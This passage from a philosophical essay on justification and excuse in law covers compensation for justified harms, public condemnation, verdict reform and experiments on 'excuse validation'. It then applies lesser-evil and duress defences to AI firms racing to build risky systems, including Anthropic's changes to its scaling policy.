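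Fletcher thinks that tort law accepts more excuses than this suggests. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians to escape a gunman on the running board. In another case, a man sounded his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that it was heading for the shore. The tug's captain, who was expecting a signal to guide him into port, steered towards the sound and ran aground. According to Fletcher, the driver and the man with the horn both took unjustified risks, and the law excused them because nobody could fairly have expected them to do better. One could also say that neither was negligent, which would be a denial rather than an excuse and so consistent with Goldberg's thesis. The victim receives no compensation on either description.

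Fletcher treats whether the victim is entitled to compensation and whether this particular person should pay it as separate questions, and he thinks an excuse affects only the second. A pedestrian injured by the driverless cab would still be entitled to compensation but could not enforce that entitlement against the driver. Fletcher suggests that the entitlement might give the pedestrian priority in a public insurance scheme.

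### Why a justified person might have to pay

Gardner's account of justification suggests one explanation. The reason against an act still holds when the act is justified, and if that reason was a duty, someone who could not perform it should do the next best thing. The hiker could not leave the furniture whole, so he should replace it. He should probably also write to the owner to explain what happened and say he is sorry about the furniture, though he need not say that he did wrong. This would still hold if he had been running from a gunman rather than a blizzard. The duty to leave the cabin alone was his, so he should make sure the owner gets the money, even if he can then recover it from the gunman. But the reason against breaking the strangler's arm also still holds, and nobody owes the strangler compensation. Such a reason therefore creates a duty to compensate only if the injured person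 also had a claim against the act.

Thomson supplies that claim by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. In Christie's summary, a person infringes someone's right if she makes false something that he had a right should be true, and she violates it only if she acts wrongly or unjustly in doing so. The hiker infringes the owner's right to an undamaged cabin without violating it, and he must pay because the owner had a right that he not do what he did. The strangler had no right that the woman leave his arm alone, so she infringed no right of his. Feinberg and Coleman add that the hiker does violate the owner's right if he fails to pay. On this view, the hiker seems to owe the owner an explanation for breaking in, not an apology, though if he refused to pay, he would owe an apology for that as well as the money.

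The distinction has harsh results when someone else created the emergency. Feinberg imagines an aggressor who holds a child in front of him as a shield while he tries to kill someone. If the threatened person can't avoid killing the child in self-defence, Feinberg thinks she should pay compensation for the death. The child had a right not to be killed, but the threatened person was as much the aggressor's victim as the child was, and it seems strange to look to her first for compensation. The distinction must also be applied carefully to the case of the *Reynolds*. If the dock's owners had a right that no ship damage their dock, a ship drifting out of control would infringe it too, but the court said that such a ship's owner would owe nothing. The dock owners' right must therefore have been narrower, perhaps a right that nobody deliberately use up their dock.

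A third explanation is that the ship's owner would otherwise be unjustly enriched. He kept his ship by using up part of somebody else's dock, and Fletcher says the court treated this as an implicit transfer of wealth. On this view the payment is like settling a shop bill, which calls for no apology. If a gunman chased the hiker into the cabin, the hiker still owes the money, because he benefited from the furniture and the gunman did not. The same reasoning gives an attractive answer about the sluice. The engineer gained nothing by opening it, so the camper's family should seek compensation from the people in the valley whose lives she was protecting.

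However, enrichment gives the wrong amounts. Suppose the *Reynolds* was worth 50,000 dollars. If it survived only because of the dock, its owner gained 50,000 dollars, but nobody thinks he owed more than the 500 dollars of damage. If it had sunk at the dock on the second night, he would have gained nothing. Under section 818 of the German Civil Code, a person who is no longer enriched does not have to pay for enrichment, yet the dock would still be broken and the crew would still have chosen to risk it. Section 904 avoids the problem by basing the payment on the loss to the owner of the damaged property.

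Fletcher's own explanation is that fairness gives everyone a right to roughly equal security. People must bear the ordinary risks they impose on one another, but they can claim for injuries from a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any they impose in return. If two sailors tie their ships to one buoy in rough weather and the ships collide, neither owes the other anything. The owner of the *Reynolds* had to pay because the ship threatened the dock in a way that the dock did not threaten the ship. On this approach, the victim's claim does not depend on how useful the risk was, so a person can have a right to run a risk and still owe compensation for the harm it causes. Fletcher's argument that a justification cancels the claim applies only where courts decide liability by weighing a risk's social costs and benefits, a method he wants to resist.

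Fairness is the best guide where a third party caused the emergency, since the gunman or the aggressor should pay first. It is little help in deciding who should apologize, because someone can owe a fair share of a cost without having anything to be sorry for. If compulsion excuses the taxi driver from paying, it seems to excuse the hiker too, since he would otherwise have frozen to death. Fletcher's theory may therefore give unexpected support to Christie's view that people owe nothing for property they destroy to save a life. The captain of the *Reynolds* could not have used the excuse of compulsion, because he was saving a ship and not his life.

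It helps to answer Fletcher's two questions separately. Thomson's distinction best explains who is entitled to compensation, since it includes the dock's owners and excludes the strangler. Fairness best explains who should provide it. The camper's family has a claim because the camper had a right not to drown, but the money should come from the dam's operator or the valley's residents, not from an engineer who did her job well.

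### Risks that come to nothing

If the engineer opens the sluice and the camper scrambles out of the gorge unhurt, she has exposed him to a 5% chance of death, but tort law would normally give him nothing. Goldberg counts the courts' insistence on an injury among the core features of tort law, and section 823 of the German Civil Code also requires one. Fletcher calls compensation a "surrogate" for equal security, but he too thinks it is due only when the risk injures someone. This is a little awkward for him, because if the camper had a right to as much security as other people, he lost that security when the water came, whether or not he drowned.

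Courts might still wait for the harm, because paying people for exposure to risk can leave the victims with too little. Suppose that the proper compensation for a death is $2 million, and that twenty campers each face a separate 5% risk of dying. On average, one will die. Those responsible could pay $2 million to the family of anyone who dies, or pay each camper $100,000 (5% of $2 million) for the exposure. The expected cost is the same. But if one camper dies, paying for exposure gives $100,000 to each of nineteen unharmed campers and leaves the bereaved family $1.9 million short.

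This argument assumes that someone will be able to pay afterwards. Take the dam that has a 1% chance of failing this year and drowning 5,000 people, and suppose that its owner has 50 million dollars:

- Compensation due if the dam fails: 5,000 × 2 million = 10 billion dollars
- Expected harm this year: 0.01 × 10 billion = 100 million dollars
- The most he can expect to pay: 0.01 × 50 million = 0.5 million dollars

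He would bear one two-hundredth of the expected harm, and the people below the dam would bear the rest. If the dam holds, they will have borne that risk without compensation. Waiting until harm occurs to compensate them is fair only if he has enough insurance, or if they are paid in advance for the exposure.

Repairing the dam would be better still. Under section 908 of the German Civil Code, a landowner whose property is at risk from the collapse of a structure on neighbouring land can demand that the person responsible take the necessary precautions. Section 907 also lets him object to a dangerous installation next door, but only if its harmful effect on his land is certain, so that section would not help against a 1% risk.

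Whether payment can make an otherwise wrongful risk permissible depends on why the risk is wrong. If the people below the dam understand the danger and freely accept money for it, their consent removes much of the objection. Without their consent, an offer of money is not enough. An engineer may not flood the gorge to go home early, even if she leaves 100,000 dollars in the camper's tent. Willingness to pay does not replace the test in Section 904 either, so a hiker who is merely chilly has no right to burn the furniture, however much he would pay for it.

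Payment matters more when the risk is reasonable overall but falls on the wrong people. Fletcher's examples include blasting and crop dusting, which the law permits on condition that those who do them pay for the damage, even if they took every care. Section 906 of the German Civil Code treats smoke and noise in a similar way. Landowners must tolerate even a material nuisance if it is customary in the area and the neighbour could not prevent it at a reasonable cost, but they can claim money if it exceeds what they can reasonably be expected to tolerate. Compensation resolves the remaining complaint in these cases, that one person profits while another suffers the harm, but it does not resolve a complaint that the danger was easy to avoid. An owner who could repair the dam for 10 million dollars should do so even if he has insured every life in the valley.

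## What may be condemned in public

People can pay for harm without anyone condemning them. The owner of the *Reynolds* had to pay for the damage to the dock, although the judges thought his crew had shown good judgment. Unlike an order to pay damages, a criminal conviction also condemns the offender.

### What condemnation adds to a penalty

Feinberg used this feature to distinguish punishments from mere penalties in a 1965 article, *The Expressive Function of Punishment*. A parking ticket and a prison sentence both take something from the offender, but punishment, he wrote, is also "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation" (quoted in *Punishment as Language*). Hanna notes that Feinberg thought a definition of legal punishment must mention both the hard treatment and the condemnation.

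This helps to explain why people tolerate some fines for those who were not at fault. Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, a set of notes on Feinberg's article, gives the example of strict liability (liability without proof of fault), which people accept when the penalty is a fine but not when it is prison. A dairy that unknowingly sells contaminated milk can treat a fine as a business cost. Its manager could hardly see a prison sentence that way, because everyone would take it to mean that she had behaved badly.

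Condemnation also matters to people other than the offender. *How to Say Things with Walls* (Skillen, 1980) quotes the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that to punish is to affirm the rule the offence denied, and that the suffering is incidental. Feinberg's example of a state failing to affirm the rule was Texas, which once treated a husband who killed his wife's lover as justified. He thought that even people with no taste for harsh punishment would object, because the state seemed to approve of the killings. An excuse would have met much of this objection, because Texas could have spared a husband who was beside himself with rage and still maintained that he should not have killed anyone.

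In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the British legal philosopher Antony Duff describes a trial as a way for citizens to call a fellow citizen to account. The prosecution must prove that the accused committed the offence, and she must then answer for it by offering a defence or accepting condemnation. On this view, a good justification or excuse is a satisfactory answer, whereas the diplomat who punches a waiter and pleads immunity has refused to answer.

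### The act and the agent

Condemning an act means holding that nobody in that situation should do it, while condemning an agent means holding the act against her. A court could condemn the act without condemning the agent in the case of the driver who was forced at gunpoint to run down and kill two pedestrians. It could declare that she should not have done it, and that nobody else may do so, while accepting that few people would have done better. The pedestrians' families would then know that the court thought she had wronged them, but she would not be convicted of murder.

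A justification normally answers both the charge against the act and the charge against the agent. If the engineer was right to open the sluice, nobody should condemn her or what she did, though everyone in the valley may regret the camper's death. An excuse answers only the charge against the agent, and a partial excuse answers only part of that charge. Guenther, in *Criminal Law Crime and Punishment*, describes a conception of punishment on which condemnation should be proportional to blameworthiness. On this view, a man who kills after severe provocation should receive less condemnation than a hired killer.

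A justified agent may still deserve condemnation for something else. If the engineer carelessly let the reservoir overfill, the public may condemn the carelessness but not the opening of the sluice. Robinson separates the act from the agent more sharply, since he condemns Jill for trying to murder Earl without condemning the killing itself. Gardner and Edwards deny that the killing was justified, so they have no reason to separate the act from the agent.

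Blame need not be harsh, or even public. *What Is an Excuse* (2018) contrasts resentment and retribution with milder responses, such as disappointment, asking for an apology or expecting less of someone in future. In *Why Blame?*, Gardner distinguishes blaming someone from reproaching her, which means conveying the blame to her. He thinks we should judge blame by whether she is blameworthy, just as we judge trust by whether someone is trustworthy. But reproach is an action, so we can also ask whether it will do any good. Publicly condemning someone is reproach on a large scale. A complete excuse rules it out because there is no blame to convey, but the lack of an excuse doesn't show that public condemnation would be wise.

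Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still have to do more than a bystander. Gardner quotes Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who felt better too readily. The public may likewise expect an excused person to explain what she did and to take care not to repeat it.

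### Rules for the public and rules for judges

Fletcher's distinction between norms for the public and norms for judges explains how a state can condemn an act but spare the person who did it. In a 1984 article, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen called the norms for the public "conduct rules" and the norms for officials "decision rules". He imagined a society where the public and officials are in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears only that theft is a crime. The officials also hear that they should acquit anyone who stole under a threat that a person of ordinary firmness could not have resisted. People under threat then still have a strong reason to resist, and officials can be merciful to those who give in.

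In real societies, the public can learn the rules that courts apply, and a person who knows that courts accept duress as a defence may give in to a threat sooner. Dan-Cohen thought that legal systems still keep these rules partly separate from the ones addressed to the public, for instance by stating defences in vague or technical language that few people outside the courts understand. This may preserve deterrence, but it also leaves people unsure how the state will judge them.

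Robinson (1990), in *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication*, wants clearer rules for the public. He argues that criminal law fails to communicate these rules because it confuses two jobs. One is to tell people in advance what they can, must and must not do. The other is to help prosecutors, juries and judges decide afterwards how far someone who broke the rules was to blame. The *Model Penal Code*'s section on self-defence looks like an example, since it permits force that a person "believes" is necessary. A reader who wants to know when he may shoot therefore learns mainly which beliefs would get him acquitted.

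The difference between justification and excuse matters most to people who have not yet acted. The textbook section *Justification versus Excuse* describes a battered woman who is deciding whether to kill her abusive partner in his sleep. She may go ahead if the killing would be justified, but if it would only be excusable, she should look for another way out, even though a jury might acquit her.

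### Counting on an excuse

Fletcher also concludes in *Excuse* that nobody can treat an excuse as permission, because an excuse leaves the prohibition unchanged. If someone breaks the law because she expects to be excused, that is a good argument against excusing her. Fletcher thinks excused acts are in some sense involuntary, and a person who acts on that expectation seems to have chosen freely.

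This is plainly right about ignorance. The shopkeeper sold the pesticide because she trusted the licensing office. Suppose instead that she suspected the office was wrong but kept its letter to show a judge. She would then have been relying on the excuse rather than the advice, and the excuse should fail. A person can, however, rely on a justification. The engineer may read the choice-of-evils provision before she opens the sluice without weakening her defence.

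Duress is less simple. A woman with a gun to her head may know that courts excuse people in her position. This knowledge can't be enough to cost her the defence, or criminal lawyers who were threatened themselves could never plead duress. It seems to matter whether she would have resisted if she hadn't expected an excuse, because then the threat alone did not overcome her. A court could rarely be sure of this, and Fletcher says only that reliance on the excuse is a good argument against allowing it.

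An excuse is also hard to use twice. Suppose a ferry company sails with too few life jackets because its supplier secretly packed some crates with rags. The company may have an excuse for the first voyage. If it discovers the shortage and sails again the next day, it can no longer plead ignorance. Nor does it help the owner to say that the courts were lenient last time, since that only shows he expected them to be lenient again.

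### What "not guilty" leaves out

Suppose a jury acquits the driver who broke the cyclist's leg when a gunman forced her to hit him. The jurors may have thought that she was right to hit him, or that she was wrong but not to blame. Or they may have thought only that the prosecution had failed to disprove her story about the gunman. The cyclist can't tell from a "not guilty" verdict whether he had a duty to let her hit him, and other drivers can't tell whether they may do the same.

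Robinson proposes reforming the verdict so that an acquittal shows whether the accused acted lawfully or broke the law without being to blame. Robinson and Darley discuss such reforms as an implication of their experiments. The verdict "not guilty by reason of insanity" is already a precedent, since people don't take it to mean that the act was permissible.

Such a reform could be unfair to some defendants. Suppose all twelve jurors want to acquit the driver, but seven think she was justified and five think she was only excused. If they had to agree on the reason, the trial might end without a verdict. A better form would have the jurors decide first whether to acquit and only then why, and would let them record that they disagreed about the reason or merely had a reasonable doubt.

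Excused defendants would also be worse off under the new system, because a court would announce that they had committed an unjustified offence. At present they receive the same verdict as people who did nothing wrong. But justified defendants would gain, since nobody could suspect that the jury had merely taken pity on them.

### Did she break the rule?

Experiments suggest that people fail to distinguish excuses from denials when they have only two answers to choose from. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw (2015) gave 153 Americans one of five stories about a person who broke a rule because of misleading evidence. In one, Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55, because her faulty speedometer shows 55. The analysis included only participants who correctly answered questions about the facts, such as the limit and Doreen's real speed. Of these, 92% said that nobody should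 criticise the person in the story, but only about half agreed that the conduct was in any sense incorrect.

A second experiment dropped the preliminary questions and asked only whether the person broke the rules. Only 56% said yes, and those who said no were about as confident as those who said yes. Turri and Blouw call this "excuse validation". They think "she broke the rules" sounds like an accusation, so people who don't want to accuse Doreen unfairly say no, even though they know how fast she was driving.

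If this is right, people should answer differently when they can admit the violation without blaming anyone. Turri and Blouw tested this by adding the word "unintentionally".

| Study | Participants | Question | Said that the person broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri and Blouw, experiment 2 | 150 | Did the person break the rules? | 56% |
| Experiment 4 | 58 | Did the person unintentionally break the rules, or not break them? | 91% |
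| Experiment 5 | 58 | Did the person break the rules? (after a chance to say "unintentionally") | 83% |
| Experiment 6 | 71 | Did he break the rules? Did he unintentionally break them? | 45%, then 75% |
| Turri, also titled *Excuse Validation* | 329 | Did the person break the rule? Did the person unintentionally break it? | 47%, then 69% |

In the sixth experiment, a ship's technician sends the wrong signal because of a misprint in his manual. Twenty-nine of the 71 participants said both that he did not break the rules and that he unintentionally broke them. The results were similar whether the mistake started a war or only forced head office to update a database by hand. In a seventh experiment, the captain told the technician that he had broken the rules. 54% of participants thought the captain was right, but 89% did when the captain added "unintentionally".

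Turri's later study compared Americans with Koreans and found similar rates in both groups. It also raised a problem for the original explanation. About 31% of participants denied even that the person had unintentionally broken the rule, although agreeing with that description would not have accused anyone. Turri suggests that some people have absorbed the norm of punishing rule-breakers so deeply that they can't acknowledge a blameless violation, but the study did not test this. Older participants were more likely to deny that the person had broken the rule, but Turri wants this replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

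Turri and Blouw also ran a control experiment in which 95 people read short versions of a story about a chess player who exceeds a time limit. In one version, the player "was tricked" about the limit. Only two of the 95 denied that he broke the rules. Turri and Blouw conclude that people validate an excuse when they know its details but not when they have only a general description. But they didn't ask these participants whether the player was to blame. Perhaps merely being told that he was tricked didn't persuade them that he had a good excuse.

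Some answers may also depend on how people understand the rule. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel (2018) criticise Turri's related work on when people may assert something. In their version of one of his stories, Maria tells a guest that she owns a certain watch because her database, which is wrong, lists it. Only 18.5% of participants thought she should tell the guest this, but 76.9% of those asked a different question thought she was permitted to. Reuter and Brössel conclude that a justified belief is enough to make an assertion permissible. People who say that Maria broke no rule may therefore mean this literally. That is plausible for an unwritten rule about assertion, but much less so for a speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

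In six experiments with 2,473 participants, reported in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues found a wider tendency for moral views to affect answers about rules. In one experiment, 127 law students judged whether people had violated rules, some with decent purposes and some with immoral ones. Frustrating a decent purpose raised the ratings by about two points on a seven-point scale, while frustrating an immoral purpose made little difference. In later experiments, the agent's knowledge also affected the answers, and people kept closer to a rule's wording when they had time to reflect. Jurors, who have hours or days, may therefore do better than people who complete an online survey in two minutes.

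Participants in Turri and Blouw's experiments were not deciding criminal cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about verdicts. Still, they give Robinson's reform some support. If people who want to spare Doreen deny that she was speeding, people who hear of an acquittal may also conclude that the defendant broke no law. A verdict that mentioned both the violation and the excuse would make that mistake less likely.

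### Is the distinction worth the trouble?

The *Model Penal Code* drafters worried that the distinction would complicate the law too much, but the experiments make that worry less serious. When participants could say that someone had unintentionally broken a rule, most did, so ordinary people don't seem to find the idea of a blameless violation difficult. But the stories had clear rules and no good reasons for breaking them. Jurors would find it much harder to decide whether the driver was justified in breaking the cyclist's leg, and for cases like that the drafters' other doubt, about drawing the line at all, still seems reasonable.

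In *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, Berman (2003) keeps the distinction but argues that most theorists wrongly define it in moral terms. His narrower claim, which uses conduct rules and decision rules, is that in criminal law a justified act is not a crime, whereas an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable. He therefore thinks that when theorists dispute whether justifications depend on the facts or on the agent's reasons, they are disputing a question of policy, which they can't settle by analysing the concept.

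Berman seems right that law and morality can diverge. In his example of the deranged and disabled intruder, the law may justify force that is morally wrong, so the neighbours may condemn an act that the court may not. Conversely, a court may excuse someone for possessing something harmless but illegal, and so find a crime without finding a moral wrong. His narrower distinction still determines whether other people may lawfully do the same thing and whether a court may call it a crime, but condemning the act morally requires a further argument.

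Chin calls the distinction practically irrelevant. Despite decades of impressive work, Chin argues, no scholar seems close to producing agreement on what justification and excuse are, which defences belong to each, or how to classify the difficult cases. Chin also does not think the distinction can help with any of these tasks. The prison escape cases support part of this complaint, since Fletcher and a federal judge classified much the same defence in opposite ways. But the judge's classification had a practical effect, because McIntosh's right to a jury instruction depended on it.

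People can also disagree about hard cases and still find the distinction useful in easy ones. When a court acquits an insane man of assault, everyone needs to know that assault is still forbidden. A court that could not judge the act separately from the agent would have to either condemn a man who was not to blame or appear to approve of what he did.

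## Which of an AI firm's defences justify and which only excuse

Most of the people in the cases so far had minutes or days to decide. A company that builds advanced AI systems has much longer. It also has a board of directors and written policies, and it may say openly that its work could end in disaster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning harms as severe as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. There is real reason not to expose people to even a small chance of such harm, so a firm that does so needs a defence, whether or not any statute prohibits what it does.

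### Can a company be excused?

Justifications are fairly easy to apply to companies. If an engineer is right to open a sluice, so is the company that employs her. Excuses are harder to apply, because many depend on fear or confusion, and a company has no feelings that could overwhelm it.

The political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can still be responsible for what it does. It must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to understand the evidence about them, and control which one it takes. Most large companies meet these conditions. List and Pettit also showed that a group's judgment can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose a board of three will release an AI system only if the safety tests are reliable and the remaining risk is acceptable:

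| Director | Are the tests reliable? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and acts on the answers, it will release the system even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. To tell whether the company was careful, we have to look at how it gathers evidence and combines people's opinions, not just at what each director believed.

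This suits some theories of excuse better than others. Fletcher's theory, which traces excuses to overwhelming pressure, hardly applies to companies. Under Gardner's, an excuse depends on whether someone lived up to the standards of a role, and a company that develops dangerous technology has a role with demanding standards. The American legal scholar William Laufer similarly proposed in *Corporate Bodies and Guilty Minds* (2006) that courts judge a company's state of mind by an objective standard that allows for its size and structure. Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Corporate Insanity Defense* (2021), argues that some companies are so disordered that a court should reform them instead of punishing them. That plea would be an exemption, and an AI firm would be unlikely to want to use it, because it would have to show that it could not govern itself.

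British law already has something close to a corporate excuse. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if an employee or agent pays a bribe to win business for it, but it has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The bribe is still a crime, but the company escapes conviction because it did what the law could fairly demand. One might instead call this defence a denial of the offence, since the offence is entitled "failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery" and a company with adequate procedures has arguably not failed.

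In 2018 a London jury rejected the defence in the case of Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that argued it did not need elaborate controls. Laufer had warned that companies may treat compliance programmes as insurance and then take less care, so a court has to ask whether the procedures existed and whether they worked.

A similar defence would make sense if an AI system attacked someone against its developer's instructions, because the system would resemble an employee who pays a bribe against company policy. The defence would be less useful for the decision to build the system, because the board makes that decision itself. Good procedures can't excuse a board for a deliberate choice, unless they led it to a reasonable mistake.

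### Pressure on directors and staff

Even if a firm had an excuse, its directors and staff would not automatically share it, because excuses are personal. Suppose a firm will go bankrupt unless it keeps up with its rivals. The *Model Penal Code* requires a threat of unlawful force for duress, and section 35 of the German Criminal Code requires a danger to life, limb or liberty. Bankruptcy involves neither, so a director who goes along with a dangerous project to protect the value of her shares has no defence under either code.

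A junior engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job is under more pressure than the director. That might be a reason to blame her less, but she would probably not meet the legal tests either. She has a better excuse if she relied on the firm's safety reports and could not check them, as the shopkeeper relied on the licensing office. The person who wrote the reports would not have this excuse.

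If the firm's act is justified, its staff usually don't need an excuse for helping, because people may normally help with a justified act. The staff therefore have a strong interest in whether the firm can offer a justification or only an excuse.

### "Better us than someone less careful"

AI firms rarely use the vocabulary of criminal law. Anthropic does write about whether its risks are "justified" by benefits, but describing the firms' defences as "lesser evil" or "duress" is an interpretation of what they say.

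In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he and his colleagues founded the company because they thought it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without it. This is a claim of lesser evil, since the firm creates some danger but says it removes more.

It is supposed to do this through a "race to the top", in which a careful firm succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its methods. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. There is also some public evidence of imitation. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own first policy in 2023.

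Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Whether the firm lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and the adoption of similar policies can't show which is larger. A rival might copy Anthropic's safeguards and also build dangerous systems a year sooner because Anthropic exists.

Anthropic's original policy relied less on comparisons with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates Anthropic's unconditional commitments from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued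 with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic may argue that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. The policy calls this comparative argument "marginal risk analysis". If Anthropic relies on it when risk across the industry is high, it must publish an analysis covering its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. In Gardner's terms, this acknowledges that a reason against an act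 remains even when the act is justified.

Some of the new commitments fit the limits of a lesser-evil defence well. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. With no rival close behind, it can't say that a less careful one would take its place if it delayed. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors when it has strong evidence that they have all contained the risk. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026, and the contents page of version 3.4 (2026) still lists an appendix of commitments about competitors.

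Critics complained that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company for announcing the change in advance but argues that others had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future cooperation between firms and governments harder.

Raz's idea that a promise excludes some reasons for breaking it helps explain the complaint. If Anthropic promised to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, its rivals' progress was probably an excluded reason, since a pause that depended on what rivals did would have been worth much less. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic can again count that reason. A court or legislature can grant a cancelling permission, but people can't normally release themselves from their own promises. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a "living document" and so never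 made an unconditional promise. That is a fair answer to the charge of promise-breaking, but it does not show that going ahead is the lesser evil.

The *Model Penal Code* leaves it to a judge or jury to decide which harm is greater. For now, Anthropic's executives, board and trust decide this themselves, although the company writes that independent third parties should ideally do it. OpenAI seems to agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes it as saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. Deciding for themselves especially damages the firms' defence if, as Thorburn thinks, a justification depends on who had the authority to decide. The firms could answer that he lets private citizens decide in an emergency, but that is harder to argue when the emergency has lasted for years.

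### Thirteen, twelve and two per cent

A hypothetical case illustrates the lesser-evil defence and its limits. Ten firms are racing to build a powerful AI system that could kill 10 million people. If one firm drops out, its safety research stops and the other nine rush to win its customers, which makes the race more dangerous. The firm deciding whether to drop out did not create the competitive pressure and has no reasonable way to escape it.

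| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The firm alone stays out | 13% | 1,300,000 |
| The firm joins the race | 12% | 1,200,000 |
| All ten firms stop | 2% | 200,000 |

The firm prevents 100,000 expected deaths by joining. It can say this even if it is no more careful than its rivals, because the benefit comes from slowing them down and continuing its research.

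The margin is smaller than it looks. The race adds ten percentage points to the 2% risk that would remain anyway, so if the firms contribute equally, each adds one point. When the firm joins, it adds one point of risk and removes two that the others would have added. It removes only twice as much risk as it creates, whereas for the engineer at the sluice the ratio was 120 to 1. A ratio of 2 to 1 is enough for the *Model Penal Code*, but a German court might doubt that the interest protected "substantially outweighs" the other.

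In one respect the firm has a better case than the engineer. She endangered a camper to save other people, but if the catastrophe would threaten everyone equally, the firm reduces each person's risk from 13% to 12% by joining. This answers much of the objection that it sacrifices some people for others.

Each of the ten firms can make the same argument, but together they raise the risk from 2% to 12%, which adds a million expected deaths, and they prevent no harm that would have occurred if they had all stopped. The group has no lesser-evil defence, because the ten firms together could have stopped, though no single firm could have brought that about. Ten justified acts add up to a wrong here because each firm's justification takes the conduct of the other nine as given, which the group can't do with its own conduct.

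It is less clear who should answer for this wrong. Ten rivals with no way of deciding together do not meet List and Pettit's conditions, because no single body controls what they all do. But each firm is justified only in joining the race while the others continue, not in refusing an agreement to stop or lobbying against a law that would stop everyone. If the other nine offered to stop provided that the tenth did too, the tenth would no longer be choosing between 13% and 12%, and it would lose its defence if it refused.

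The assumption that there is no reasonable way out therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that dropping out had a 10% chance of leading the other nine to stop. The expected risk would be 11.9% (0.90 × 13% + 0.10 × 2%), slightly less than the 12% if the firm joined. But if joining gave the firm a 1% chance of persuading the others to stop, the expected risk of joining would also be 11.9% (0.99 × 12% + 0.01 × 2%). With differences this small, a firm can hardly be confident that joining is the lesser evil unless it has examined the alternatives carefully.

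Suppose that joining does reduce the risk to 12%, but the firm joins for the revenue. On Robinson's theory the act is still justified, because the facts alone are enough. A firm that knows the risk will fall also meets the tests of the *Model Penal Code* and Fletcher, but not Gardner's, which requires the firm to join because the risk will fall. A firm that never asked about the risk meets only Robinson's test. It also fails Edwards's, because it would have had no excuse if joining had raised the risk.

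Real companies have mixed motives, and a firm that expects to make the race safer needs revenue to stay in it. A useful test is whether the firm would have stayed out if it had estimated that joining raised the risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A record of stopping would be stronger evidence than a statement of intention, and OpenAI provides a limited example. It says it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This suggests that the company sometimes puts safety before revenue, though holding back one model is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race.

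### "Competition leaves us no choice"

In July 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition on slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no firm could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. An Anthropic executive gave a similar reason for the February policy change. In a remark quoted by Semafor, the executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

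A firm that says "We can't slow down alone" may mean that slowing down would make the world less safe, because careless rivals would take over. This is the lesser-evil defence again, and it would justify going on. Or the firm may mean that it would lose customers, investors and staff. That is a plea of pressure, which could at most excuse going on. The two often go together, since a firm that loses its customers also loses its influence, but they need different evidence. To use the lesser-evil defence, the firm has to show what would happen to everyone else if it slowed down.

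The plea is weak as an excuse. It is not duress, because a competitor who builds a better product threatens no one with unlawful force. A plea of necessity would fail the Canadian test of proportion even if the firm had no reasonable alternative, because the loss of a company is not proportionate to a risk of 100,000 expected deaths.

The firms' recent conduct also weakens the defence that they had no choice. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other firms followed comparable standards. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. These pauses show that a firm can survive a temporary slowdown, but not that it could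 survive stopping for years while its rivals continued.

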